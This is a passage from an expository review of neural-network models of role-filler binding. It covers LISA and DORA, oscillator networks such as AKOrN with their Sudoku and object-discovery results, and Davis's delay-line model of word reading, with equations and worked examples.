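- Role-binding units. One connects to John and lover, the other to Mary and beloved.
- A proposition unit, which connects to both role-binding units.

The units in the upper three layers are localist, and each belongs to a single analog. If Mary appears in two stories, each story has its own unit for her, but both connect to the same semantic units. One story can therefore activate another simply by having a similar meaning.

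When the proposition unit becomes active, it excites both role-binding units. These inhibit each other, and random noise determines which becomes more active. If it is the unit for John as lover, it suppresses the other and activates the units for John and lover, which activate their semantic units. After about 25 milliseconds, by Hummel and Holyoak's estimate, an inhibitory unit shuts the first role-binding unit off. The other then becomes active, and the features of Mary fire together with those of beloved. The two groups keep alternating as long as the proposition is active. "Mary loves John" would use the same object, role and semantic units, but the features of John would fire with those of beloved.

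LISA needs its role-binding units, which are a conjunctive code, to store facts. On the semantic units, timing expresses the binding, and John's features are the same in every role. Hummel and Holyoak note that people with severe amnesia can lose the ability to store new facts without a catastrophic loss of reasoning. This fits a division between lasting and momentary bindings, but it does not show that momentary bindings depend on timing.

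LISA has less parallelism than SHRUTI, which lets one entity fill several roles in a single phase, because LISA uses distributed codes. If it activated "John loves Mary" and "Sam hates John" at the same time, the features of lover and hated would fire together with John's and blend into one confused role. LISA therefore handles one role at a time. It also has to process "Sam knows that John loves Mary" in two steps, first activating "Sam knows X", with a single unit standing for X, and then unpacking X into John and Mary.

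### Retrieving and mapping an analog

Retrieval starts from the driver, the situation the reasoner is currently attending to. Its propositions fire one after another, and each produces a pattern of activation on the semantic units. These patterns excite similar propositions throughout long-term memory, and the stored analogs compete to become active.

Mapping matches the elements of one analog to those of the other. Suppose the driver contains "John loves Mary" and the other analog contains "Bill likes Susan" and "Peter fears Beth". When the units for John and lover fire together, John's features excite the units for Bill and Peter equally. But loving shares more features with liking than with fearing, so the role-binding unit for Bill receives more input and wins the competition. It then passes activity back down to the unit for Bill, which becomes more active than the unit for Peter.

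LISA records the result in mapping connections, which link units of the same type in the two analogs. A connection grows stronger when its two units are active together and weaker when only one is. When the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ grows by $\Delta w_{ij}$, each of the $n$ other mapping connections into unit $i$ shrinks by

$$\frac{\Delta w_{ij}}{n}$$

and the same happens to the other connections out of $j$. Thus if John comes to match Bill, he matches Peter less.

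Early matches guide later ones. *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture* (Hummel and Holyoak, 2003) gives an example. In one analog, Tom loves Sally and bought a Honda. In the other, Mike loves Emily and bought a Mazda, while Bill bought a Toyota. The purchases alone do not settle whether the Honda matches the Mazda or the Toyota. But once the two "loves" statements have connected Tom to Mike, Tom's unit excites Mike's directly, and the Honda is matched to the Mazda.

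LISA uses the same process for retrieval and mapping. The main difference is that mapping connections can form only between analogs in working memory, so retrieval has to rely on similarity of meaning. This helps to explain a result from Mark Keane, who found that 88 percent of participants recalled a story about a surgeon treating a brain tumour when they met the ray problem one to three days later, but only 12 percent recalled the general's story. Once he cued the story, about 86 percent found the solution in either case.

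Hummel and Holyoak gave LISA the same ray problem. Its retrieval score was higher for the surgeon's story (0.43) than for the general's (0.23), as in Keane's results, but the gap was much smaller. When mapping, LISA matched all seven objects in the surgeon's story and six of the seven in the general's. It also reproduced the direction of all eight differences that Hummel and Holyoak took from Brian Ross's experiments with probability problems. For instance, a familiar story line helped Ross's students recall an old formula even when the people and objects had swapped roles, but the swap made them worse at filling in the variables.

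### The boys and the dogs

LISA's working memory has the same kind of limit as SHRUTI's. Hummel and Holyoak put it at four to six groups firing in turn, based on recordings from the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Each group holds one binding, so "John loves Mary" takes two groups and "Mary gave John flowers" takes three, for a total of five. SHRUTI's limit applies to entities, so SHRUTI would need only three for both sentences, one each for John, Mary and the flowers.

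The limit matters because LISA updates its mapping connections only after all the propositions in working memory have fired. In one test, LISA had to match "Abe is taller than Bill" and "Bill is taller than Charles" with two statements placing communism to the left of socialism and socialism to the left of capitalism. LISA failed when working memory held one statement at a time and succeeded when it held two.

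In a harder problem, which Holyoak and Paul Thagard devised in 1989, solvers must match each boy to a dog and each boy's trait to a dog's trait. The rows below show the solution, but solvers see the statements in a less helpful order.

| Boys | Dogs |
|---|---|
| Bill is smart and tall | Rover is hungry and friendly |
| Steve is smart | Fido is hungry |
| Tom is timid and tall | Blackie is frisky and friendly |

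Being smart is unrelated to being hungry, so only the pattern of repeated names and traits can determine the matches. Holyoak and Thagard's earlier program, ACME, evaluates all possible matches at once and solves this problem as easily as a meaningful one. People find this problem much less natural than a meaningful one. Six of eight college students solved it within three minutes, apparently by treating it as a puzzle. They might notice that Steve and Fido each have only one trait, then work through the rest step by step.

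LISA fails with one statement at a time in working memory, and with all five statements about the boys together, which is within its limit. It succeeds only with all ten statements at once, which is far beyond that limit. If "Fido is hungry" becomes "Fido is clever", LISA can solve the problem one statement at a time, because "clever" is similar in meaning to "smart". Such changes also make the problem easier for people. People are faster when the first statements in the two lists correspond, and LISA succeeds in that case too.

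LISA has difficulties more like people's than ACME does, since ACME solves the problem easily. But people eventually solve the original problem, and LISA can't, because it has no way to count traits or describe the lists differently. To reproduce the effect of order, Hummel and Holyoak had to add a statement to each list saying which fact came first. They also admit that the evidence about how people solve the problem is only suggestive. A small working memory explains LISA's failure, and a model could have one without synchrony. For example, Graeme Halford's STAR model, which binds with tensor products, also limits how much it can process at once.

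LISA is sometimes more flexible than earlier models, which could match a predicate only with another that had the same number of roles. LISA does not have this restriction. For example, it matched "Abe is tall" and "Bill is short" with "Chris is taller than Dean", pairing Abe with Chris and Bill with Dean.

### Dynamic binding with or without synchrony

Hummel and Irving Biederman had already used synchrony in their 1992 model of object recognition. Units for the features of one part of an object fire together, and out of step with the units for other parts, so the network can distinguish a cone on top of a brick from a brick on top of a cone. LISA applies the same idea to propositions. Hummel and Holyoak argue that perception and reasoning are alike in that both have to represent structure.

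However, they require only some form of dynamic binding, not synchrony in particular, and they expect any realistic form to have a limited number of tags for marking bindings. They mention a network by Michael Mozer and colleagues that uses imaginary numbers as tags. The evidence against synchrony in the visual cortex therefore does not refute their theory, although it weakens the case that LISA in particular is neurally plausible. This flexibility also makes the theory harder to test, because no single finding about timing could refute it.

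### Learning roles by comparison

The main objection to LISA is that its designers write its propositions by hand. They also choose the features of every object and role, and usually the order in which propositions fire. These choices can affect the results. For instance, Abe matched Chris because the designers gave "tall" and the first role of "taller than" one feature in common out of four. LISA shows what a network can do with structured representations, but not how it could acquire them.

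DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), a successor from 2008, is a reply to this objection. It starts with objects as unstructured lists of features and learns roles by comparing them. Suppose DORA compares a ball on one screen with a paddle on another, and each is higher than something else on its screen:

1. DORA maps the ball to the paddle, so their units become active together.
2. Features that the two share receive input from both and become about twice as active as the rest.
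3. DORA recruits a new unit and connects it to the active features, most strongly to the most active ones.
4. The new unit now mainly represents "higher", and DORA can bind it to other objects.

If both objects also happened to be red, the first version of the role would include redness. Further comparisons with objects of other colours would weaken the role's connection to redness. DORA then uses comparison to join roles into relations. A higher object tends to appear with a lower one. When DORA compares two such pairs, it recruits a proposition unit that links the two roles to form the relation "above".

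DORA also changes the timing, firing a role and its filler one after the other, whereas LISA fires them together. DORA represents the ball being above the paddle by firing units in the order "higher", ball, "lower", paddle. The ball fires just before "lower" as well as just after "higher", but a slower role-binding unit stays active through each pair and keeps the pairs separate. This binding by asynchrony suits a model that has to learn its roles. LISA can fire roles and objects together because it represents them with different semantic units. In DORA, "higher" starts out as a feature of an object, and if it fired at the same time as the ball's other features, nothing would show which features belonged to the role.

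The original DORA still depended mostly on hand-coded features such as "more" and "less". In 2022 Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, added a circuit that finds them. It assumes that larger magnitudes activate more units. For objects $a$ and $b$, the difference in size, for example, is

$$E_{a,b} = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)$$

which is positive if $a$ is larger, negative if $b$ is larger, and zero if they are equal. The circuit detects this through timing. The object with the larger value wins the competition and fires first, so one unit learns to respond to early firing ("more"), another to late firing ("less"), and another to simultaneous firing ("same"). The same units work for height, width or any other magnitude.

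In the first simulation, DORA received 150 scenes with two to five shapes each. After about 1,000 unsupervised learning trials, it had learned all 15 relations the researchers had defined, including above, wider and same-size. With 50 dimensions instead of five, it needed about 10,000 trials.

This answers much, but not all, of the objection. The designers no longer build in "above", but they still supply a circuit for comparing magnitudes, a visual system that has already separated the objects, and the procedure for recruiting units. The circuit would also label things "more" or "less" on features that are not magnitudes, so something else must decide when to use it. Doumas and colleagues argue that DORA could learn relations such as chasing or loving in the same way, but they acknowledge that finding the features all cases share is the hard part.

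### From Breakout to Pong

Doumas and colleagues then tested whether DORA could transfer what it had learned from one video game to another. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle left and right to hit a ball at a wall of bricks. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent.

DORA learned its relations from screens of 250 games of random play, then spent 1,000 games learning which moves earned rewards. It learned, for example, to move right when the ball was to the right of the paddle. When it switched to Pong, it mapped moving up to moving right and inferred that it should move up when the ball was above the paddle.

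The researchers compared DORA with four conventional networks. One was a deep Q-network, a standard design that learns from rewards, which worked directly from the screen. The others were a second deep Q-network, a deep network trained by back-propagation and a graph network, all with the same visual system as DORA. Their training ran from about 4,000 to 31,000 games. All five models played Breakout well. DORA then played Pong well from its first game, while the four networks scored zero. People also transferred between the games, but they had far more prior experience than any of the models.

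DORA transferred and these networks did not, but the comparison favoured DORA. The researchers told it which relations mattered for Breakout, mainly whether the ball was to the left or right of the paddle, and they admit that a full account would have to explain how a learner selects them. DORA also started Pong with relational descriptions of the available moves. None of the four networks received relations as input, so the test cannot show how a conventional network would do with the same information. In a follow-up, *Learning Rules from Rewards*, Puebla and Doumas (2022) addressed the missing step of learning from rewards which relations to use.

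A second comparison was less fair. The researchers trained the four networks on Pong until they played competently, then tested them on Breakout again, where they did very badly. DORA returned to Breakout with no significant loss, but it had received no training on Pong that could have overwritten what it had learned. DORA adds new units and leaves the old ones in place, so it might well have kept its skill after such training, but this experiment did not test that.

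The researchers also weakened the inhibition that makes DORA's units take turns firing. When they weakened it from the start, DORA learned no useful roles and still struggled with Breakout after 20,000 games. When they weakened it after DORA had learned Breakout, DORA could not transfer what it had learned to Pong. So DORA needs this timing, but the results don't show that other kinds of network do.

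Another simulation is closer to Marcus's test with untrained items. Doumas and colleagues created six objects with features that DORA had never encountered. For three of the objects, they gave DORA three statements: the first is bigger than the second, the second is bigger than the third, and the first is bigger than the third. For the other three objects, they gave only the first two statements, and DORA inferred the missing one in all 100 runs. It could do so because, as in SHRUTI, the units for a relation do not depend on what fills its roles.

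### Comparisons with children

If DORA learns relations as people do, comparison should help people discover them. Doumas and Hummel (2013), in *Comparison and Mapping Facilitate Relation Discovery and Predication*, confirmed this prediction in two experiments. This supports DORA's account of learning, but a model with a different way of binding could also learn by comparison.

Doumas and colleagues compared DORA's progress with that of children in two older experiments. In one, from 1974, Nelson and Benedict showed children two similar pictures and asked, for example, which fence was taller. Children of about four were wrong 34 percent of the time, five-year-olds 18 percent and six-year-olds 5 percent. The researchers stopped DORA's learning after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 trials and found that its errors fell in a similar way.

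In the other experiment, from 1998, Rattermann and Gentner hid a sticker under one of three objects, say the largest, and the child had to look under the object with the same relative size in another set. But one object in the child's set was an exact copy of an object with a different relative size. The percentage of correct choices rose with age, and it was lower when the objects were detailed and colourful:

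| Age | Simple shapes | Detailed objects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 54% | 32% |
| 4 to 5 | 62% | 38% |
| 5 to 6 | 95% | 68% |

DORA again followed a similar course, at 850, 1,500 and 2,500 trials. The two schedules agree fairly well, at about 1,000 trials per year from the age of four, although the youngest group's figure does not fit that rate. The match for detailed objects is weaker evidence, because the researchers added a step, only for those objects, that let DORA match two items by overall similarity before it considered relations. Both experiments also tested different children at each age, so they can't show whether an individual child improves along the path that DORA takes.

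### Rhythms in the brain during speech

Martin and Doumas looked for evidence of DORA's timing in the brain in *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure* (2017). They used an experiment in which Nai Ding and colleagues played people synthesised speech in Mandarin and English at a steady four syllables per second. Some sequences were lists of unrelated words, such as "walk egg nine house". Others formed phrases, such as "flat table angry birds", or whole sentences, such as "new plans gave hope".

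Recordings from the cortex showed rhythms at 4, 2 and 1 cycles per second, which matched the rates of the syllables, phrases and sentences, respectively. Ding and colleagues found that neither the sound of the speech nor the predictability of the words explained the two slower rhythms. The brain therefore seems to track phrases and sentences even when the sound doesn't clearly mark their boundaries.

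Martin and Doumas gave such sentences to DORA, and its units produced similar rhythms. In their example, "fun games waste time", each word unit fires for 250 milliseconds. The units for "fun games" and "waste time" each stay active for two words, and the sentence unit stays active for all four. Martin and Doumas argue that the cortical rhythms, like DORA's, reflect the building of structure.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the match is weak evidence for it. DORA has separate layers for words, phrases and sentences, and each higher unit stays active while the units below it fire in turn. With four words per second and two words per phrase, rhythms of 4, 2 and 1 cycles per second follow almost automatically. Any model with units that stay active for the length of a phrase or sentence would produce them, whether or not it used timing to bind roles to fillers. These rhythms are also much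 slower than those required for binding in LISA. A group of units in LISA fires for about 25 milliseconds at a time, a tenth as long as a word in this experiment, so the recordings are little evidence of whether the brain binds by synchrony on that faster scale.

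## Oscillating units in trained deep networks

The designers of SHRUTI and LISA decided which units would fire together. Researchers have since built synchrony into deep networks, where training determines which units synchronise. Each unit in these networks has a direction instead of sending spikes, and units that point the same way count as synchronised.

In David Reichert and Thomas Serre's 2013 framework, a unit's activity is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length shows how strongly a feature is present, and its angle, or phase, shows which object the feature belongs to. When a unit adds up its inputs, arrows with the same angle reinforce each other and opposite arrows cancel.

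In *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023), Sindy Löwe and colleagues extended each unit's activity from a two-dimensional vector to one with more dimensions. Their network could separate the objects in simple artificial images, although it tended to group objects of the same colour. On photographs it did little better than dividing the picture into rectangles, unless it received its input from DINO, a large pretrained image network.

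### A unit that rotates

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, fixed the length of the arrows and let units turn one another. They named the network AKOrN. It builds on Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of how coupled oscillators fall into step, in which the phase $\theta_i$ of oscillator $i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

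Oscillator $i$ has a natural frequency $\omega_i$, but the other oscillators also influence its phase. A positive $J_{ij}$ brings the phases of oscillators $i$ and $j$ closer together, and a negative one drives them towards opposite phases.

In AKOrN, unit $i$ is an arrow $\mathbf{x}_i$ of length one in $N$ dimensions. At each step the network computes a change and adds a fraction of it:

$$\Delta\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{\Omega}_i\mathbf{x}_i + \text{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}_i}\Big(\mathbf{c}_i+\sum_j \mathbf{J}_{ij}\mathbf{x}_j\Big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i \leftarrow \frac{\mathbf{x}_i+\gamma\,\Delta\mathbf{x}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i+\gamma\,\Delta\mathbf{x}_i\rVert}$$

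- $\mathbf{\Omega}_i\mathbf{x}_i$ is the natural frequency, which rotates the unit even when nothing pulls on it.
- $\mathbf{c}_i$ comes from the image or the previous layer. It stays constant during the steps and pulls the unit towards one direction.
- $\mathbf{J}_{ij}$ is a matrix of connection weights, so unit $j$ can pull unit $i$ towards its own direction or towards a rotated version of it.
- $\text{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}_i}(\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{y} - \langle\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x}_i\rangle\mathbf{x}_i$ removes the part of the pull that lies along the arrow and so cannot turn it.
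- $\gamma$ is the step size, and the division restores the arrow's length to one.

Training determines $\mathbf{\Omega}$, $\mathbf{J}$ and $\gamma$. The connections can form a convolution, in which only neighbouring units in the image affect each other, or use attention, which recomputes the connection strengths at every step. After the last step, a readout layer computes weighted sums of the arrows and passes the lengths of these sums to the next layer. A sum is long when its arrows align, so the lengths indicate which units have aligned.

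### Two units falling into step

Suppose two units in two dimensions have no natural frequency and no input, a connection of 1 in each direction, and a step size of 0.25. Unit 1 starts at $(1,0)$ and unit 2 at $(0,1)$. The pull on unit 1 is $(0,1)$, and the projection keeps all of it because none of it lies along unit 1. Unit 1 moves to $(1, 0.25)$, which the division shortens to $(0.97, 0.24)$, a turn of 14 degrees. Unit 2 turns by the same amount in the opposite direction. In general, each unit turns by $\arctan(0.25\sin d)$, where $d$ is the angle between them.

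| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Gap | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0° | 90.0° | 90.0° | 0.00 |
| 1 | 14.0° | 76.0° | 61.9° | −0.47 |
| 2 | 26.5° | 63.5° | 37.0° | −0.80 |
| 3 | 35.0° | 55.0° | 19.9° | −0.94 |
| 4 | 39.9° | 50.1° | 10.2° | −0.98 |

The last column measures how far the units still are from satisfying their connections and inputs:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{J}_{ij}\mathbf{x}_j-\sum_i\mathbf{c}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i$$

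For this pair, it is minus the cosine of the gap. With connections of −1, the units would turn until they pointed in opposite directions.

This example is close to Kuramoto's original model, but two dimensions work badly for object discovery and Sudoku. AKOrN solved 0.3 percent of ordinary Sudoku puzzles with $N=2$ and all of them with $N=4$. A direction in four dimensions does not correspond to a position in a cycle, as a direction in two dimensions does. AKOrN's groups are also all active at every step, whereas LISA's are active in turn. AKOrN therefore still marks a group by agreement among its units, but this agreement has mostly lost its connection with firing time.

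### Finding objects

Miyato and colleagues first tested whether AKOrN could separate the objects in an image without labels. They trained it to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. They then used a separate clustering program to group the network's output features and compared the groups with the true outlines of the objects. Their score, which ignores the background, is 0 for random grouping and 100 for a perfect match.

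Their baselines also repeat one layer several times with the same weights, but have ordinary units. The researchers kept the number of parameters, memory use and computing cost roughly equal. The results for dSprites, a set of images with up to six simple shapes, show what each ingredient contributes:

| Connections | Ordinary units | Rotating units |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 29.1 | 63.8 |
| Attention | 68.1 | 78.3 |

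Rotating units helped with both kinds of connection, but attention without them did better than convolution with them.

The gain was smaller on CLEVRTex, which has scenes of up to ten textured objects. With two layers and attention, AKOrN scored 80.5 and the baseline 76.3. When objects and background shared similar textures, the scores were 67.7 and 61.9. AKOrN's lead also depends on how the networks encode position. In one-layer versions with a standard position encoding, AKOrN scored 72.0 and the baseline 66.9. The encoding used in the main tests raised AKOrN to 75.6 but did not improve the baseline, while a third common encoding lowered AKOrN to 65.7.

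A larger AKOrN with finer feature maps scored 88.5 on CLEVRTex, below the 92.9 of the best slot-based network in the main comparison, which stores each object in one of a fixed set of vectors. On photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, AKOrN's groups overlapped with the true objects by 50.3 percent, compared with 44.3 percent for DINO and 40.7 percent for rotating features applied to DINO. AKOrN was the first synchrony-based network to handle photographs without using another network's features. But the photograph tests had no matched baseline with ordinary units, so they do not show how much the rotation contributed.

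### Sudoku with fewer clues

The researchers trained AKOrN on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in. They tested it on 1,000 similar puzzles and on 18,000 harder ones with 17 to 34 digits. The table gives the percentage of boards that each network completed without error.

| Network | Ordinary puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| Repeated attention, 16 steps | 99.7 | 14.1 |
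| AKOrN, 16 steps | 99.8 | 16.6 |
| Repeated attention, 32 steps | 95.7 | 34.4 |
| AKOrN, 128 steps | 100.0 | 51.7 |
| AKOrN with voting | 100.0 | 89.5 |

At 16 steps, the number used in training, AKOrN's lead on the harder puzzles is no larger than the variation between training runs. When both networks run for longer, AKOrN keeps improving, while the baseline gains less and begins to fail on ordinary puzzles.

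Voting means running AKOrN from many random starting states and keeping the answer with the lowest energy. Miyato and colleagues give two different settings for the 89.5 percent result, 4,096 starts of 128 steps and 1,000 starts of 512 steps. Either way, the network makes about half a million updates per puzzle. The best earlier method they list solved 62.1 percent, but the last row of the table does not compare methods using equal amounts of computation.

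Without natural frequencies, which make the units oscillate by themselves, AKOrN still solved 49.6 percent of the harder puzzles in 128 steps. They did matter for voting, where choosing the result with the lowest final energy from 100 starts raised accuracy to 74.0 percent in the full network but lowered it to 46.8 percent in the version without them.

### Stronger networks without oscillation

These tests used a plain baseline. *C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a better attention network, ItrSA++, with ordinary units and about three million parameters, roughly as many as AKOrN. Even without voting, ItrSA++ was more accurate than AKOrN on the harder Sudoku puzzles, on another difficult set called Sudoku Extreme, and on finding the shortest path through a maze. The original AKOrN solved none of the mazes. *C-voting* also showed that voting can use confidence instead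 of energy, so it works for networks that have no energy function. Keeping the answer with the highest confidence raised AKOrN's accuracy on the harder puzzles by 4.9 points over energy voting.

AKOrN did better after some changes. Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, added an ordinary feedforward layer to it and removed the natural frequency. They compared it with ItrSA++ and with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small transformer that runs repeatedly, using the same training data for all three. Without voting, at each network's usual running length, the percentages of correct solutions were:

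| Network | Sudoku Extreme | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Modified AKOrN | 79.1 | 72.6 |
| ItrSA++ | 69.2 | 80.0 |
| TRM | 68.4 | 92.0 |

Rotating units therefore improve a plain attention network of equal size and compute, but they have no consistent advantage over well-designed networks without them. The modified AKOrN no longer oscillates in the usual sense, since its units turn only in response to the input and to one another. The comparison is inexact because the three networks differ in training method and computation per step.

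AKOrN's best results also depend on attention to carry information between positions. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) makes this point and proposes replacing attention with a formula based on synchronisation. Kuramoto units also have other uses. *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference* (2026) classifies small images of digits and clothing with a network of only 2,656 adjustable couplings between oscillators. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses an AKOrN encoder to resist images altered to fool a classifier.

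### Groups and roles

Object discovery requires a network to group the features of an object, but not to represent relations. If the patches of a cone align with one another, and those of a brick do too, the network has separated the two objects, but the alignment does not represent that the cone is on top of the brick. SHRUTI and LISA use the same kind of grouping to bind roles, because each group includes a unit for a role such as lover. AKOrN could do this too if it had units for roles, but its object-discovery training does not require it to learn them.

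Sudoku comes closer to role-filler binding, since each cell can be treated as a role and its digit as the filler. Kamiya and colleagues found that when AKOrN solves a puzzle, the vectors for cells with the same digit point in nearly the same direction, and those for cells with different digits move apart. This resembles SHRUTI, where every role that Mary fills fires in phase with Mary. But the same clusters form in ItrSA++ and TRM, and in all three networks the strength of the clusters distinguished correct from incorrect boards almost perfectly. Pushing the vectors further apart while TRM ran also raised its accuracy on Sudoku Extreme from 68.4 to 74.2 percent. An ordinary network with no mechanism for synchrony can therefore learn to represent a digit in much the same way in every cell.

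The harder puzzles also test something different from the generalization Marcus and others had in mind. They have fewer clues but use the same nine digits, and each digit almost certainly appeared in every cell at some point in the training puzzles. A closer test would keep the digit 7 out of the top row during training and then check whether the network could place it there.

*Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony* (Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues, 2024) tests binding more directly. In its "shell game", a network is given two images of two objects and must detect whether the objects have exchanged colours, orientations or both. The same features are present either way, so the network has to represent which feature was where. A network with ordinary units got 45 percent right when the objects had changed places, which was close to chance. A version with complex-valued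 units, which could use phase to encode location, solved the task perfectly.

This shows that a network can learn to bind features to places by phase, but the ordinary network was at a disadvantage because its second layer averaged over all positions, to roughly imitate higher visual areas, and so lost most of the information about location. Phase preserved that information through the averaging, and a network that kept location in some other way might have done as well.

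Muzellec and colleagues then used short videos in which a target moves among ten other objects while their colours and shapes change. The viewer must say whether the target ends up in a blue square. People did this easily, while standard deep networks struggled, especially with colours that had not appeared in training. The complex-valued network came close to human performance. Its phase can mark the target regardless of the target's current appearance, much as a role binding should not depend on the filler. But the task needs only one such mark, to separate the target from everything else, whereas representing "John loves Mary" takes at least two.

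## Delay lines in a model of word reading

The networks in the previous section use phase to mark which features belong together. Phase can also mark order, if units that fire earlier in a cycle stand for earlier items. Colin Davis built a model of word reading on this idea in *The Spatial Coding Model of Visual Word Identification* (2010). Readers must distinguish "cat" from "act", which contain the same letters, while recognising A as the same letter in both. The positions are the roles here, and the letters are their fillers.

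### Shifted and swapped letters

The simplest code for letter order is a conjunctive one, in which "cat" activates units for C in first position, A in second position and T in third position. James McClelland and David Rumelhart used this code in their 1981 interactive activation model, which many later models of reading built on.

The code fails when letters shift position. In "wildcat", the letters of "cat" are in positions five to seven, so none of the three units for "cat" becomes active. Yet skilled readers see the "cat" in "wildcat" and even in invented words such as "supercat".

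A position-specific code also fails when letters swap places. It treats "golve" and "gatve" as equally similar to "glove", because each has only G, V and E in the same places as "glove". Masked priming experiments show that people do not. In these experiments, a string of letters (the prime) flashes on a screen for about 55 milliseconds before a target in capitals replaces it, and the person decides as quickly as possible whether the target is a word. Manuel Perea and Stephen Lupker found that people responded to words such as GLOVE 30 milliseconds faster after primes like "golve" than after primes like "gatve".

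### Letters that arrive together

In its basic form, Davis's model has one unit for each letter, which responds to that letter in any position. Davis describes these units as mental symbols in Fodor's sense. A scanning circuit moves across the word from left to right and makes the letter units fire one after another within each cycle. When the model reads "brain", B fires in phase 1, R in phase 2, and so on up to N in phase 5. When it reads "brian", the same five units fire, but I fires before A.

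The unit for the word "brain" uses delay lines to detect whether its letters fired in the right order. The lines from B, R, A, I and N have delays of four, three, two, one and zero phases. When the letters fire in order, from B in phase 1 to N in phase 5, all five signals reach the word unit in phase 5. The unit responds most strongly when its signals arrive together. Unlike the delays in SHRUTI, these differ from link to link, and they store the spelling of the word.

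Suppose that letter $i$ of the stored word should be in position $w_i$ but is in position $x_i$ in the string on the page. With a delay of $K - w_i$, where $K$ is a constant, its signal arrives in phase $K + x_i - w_i$. The constant is the same for every letter, so only the difference matters:

$$d_i = x_i - w_i$$

The delay line thus subtracts the letter's expected position from its actual one. Readers are also somewhat uncertain about where each letter is, so Davis spreads each signal over neighbouring phases in a bell curve of width $\sigma$. The total signal around phase $p$ is

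$$S(p) = \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-d_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the match between the string and a stored word of $L$ letters is the highest point of this sum, divided by the number of letters:

$$\text{match} = \frac{\max_p S(p)}{L}$$

A perfect match requires all the differences to be equal, but they don't have to be zero.

### Three matches

The table shows the differences and the matches for three strings, with $\sigma = 1$. The last row gives the share of the stored word's letters that a position-specific code would count as correct.

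| Letter of stored word | "wetbrain" against "brain" | "brian" against "brain" | "lager" against "regal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Second | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Third | 6 − 3 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Fourth | 7 − 4 = 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Fifth | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| **Match** | **1.00** | **0.84** | **0.25** |
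| Position-specific code | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In "wetbrain", each letter of "brain" comes three places later than it does in "brain" alone. The five signals still arrive together, three phases later than usual, so the match is perfect.

In "brian", three signals arrive in phase 0. The A signal arrives one phase late and the I signal one phase early, and each adds $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61, to the sum at phase 0. The total is 4.21, which gives a match of 0.84.

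In "lager", no two signals arrive together. At phase 0, the G adds 1, the E and the A add about 0.14 each, and the R and the L add almost nothing. The total is 1.27, which gives a match of 0.25.

The full model also has special units for the first and last letters of the string, because swaps at the ends of a word disrupt reading more than swaps in the middle. These units count as two extra letters in the match, which changes the three matches to 0.86, 0.89 and 0.18. The match for "wetbrain" falls slightly because the string does not begin with B. The special units form a small conjunctive code, since B as a first letter and B as a last letter have different units.

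### Words with repeated letters

A single unit for O cannot represent both Os in "book", because it would have to fire in two phases of the same cycle. SHRUTI has a similar problem with two instances of one predicate. Davis solves this by having several copies of each letter unit and letting any copy of O count as an O for any word.

The copies require an extra layer of receiver units between the letters and each word unit, and these receivers apply the delays. The unit for "stoop" has one bank of receivers for each of its five letters, and each bank has a receiver for every copy of its letter. When the string is "stoop", both Os reach both O banks, which gives four possible pairings. Receivers with the same difference support one another, and all others inhibit one another. The S, the T and the P all have a difference of 0, so the O pairings with a difference of 0 win. When the string is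 "stop", inhibition between the banks prevents its single O from counting twice, and the match is 0.72.

This partly restores position-specific coding. The version that Davis simulated has a copy of each letter unit in each of twelve channels, one per position, so O in third place and O in fourth place activate different units. "Brain" alone needs 60 receivers. But a copy's channel does not affect the match, because the phase encodes the position and each word unit treats all copies alike. Davis also notes that four copies would be enough for every English word and would not have to correspond to positions.

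This version of the model doesn't learn, so the word units treat the copies alike only because the designer connected them that way. If a network had to learn the connections from each copy separately, it would have the difficulty that Marcus described.

### How well the model predicts priming

Davis gave the model a vocabulary of 30,605 words and simulated more than 25 priming experiments with one set of parameters. The word units compete, and the simulation measures how many cycles pass before the model accepts the target as a word. The parameters make one cycle correspond to roughly one millisecond. Across 61 priming effects, the correlation between the model and the human data was 0.95. Davis also tested versions with one feature removed:

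| Version | Correlation with human data |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.95 |
| No special units for end letters | 0.92 |
| Letters must be near their usual positions | 0.91 |
| No uncertainty about position | 0.73 |
| Original interactive activation model | 0.63 |

The main advantage of the delay lines is that they let the model recognise shifted words, but this adds little to the overall correlation. A position-specific code does nearly as well if it tolerates small errors of position. The two versions differ mainly on primes that lack some of the target's letters. For instance, "lcony" speeds up responses to BALCONY by 37 milliseconds. The full model predicts a speed-up of 24 cycles and the position-specific version only 2. Davis reasonably gives the position-specific version's failure here more weight than the overall correlation, because the same kind of priming appeared in four separate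 experiments.

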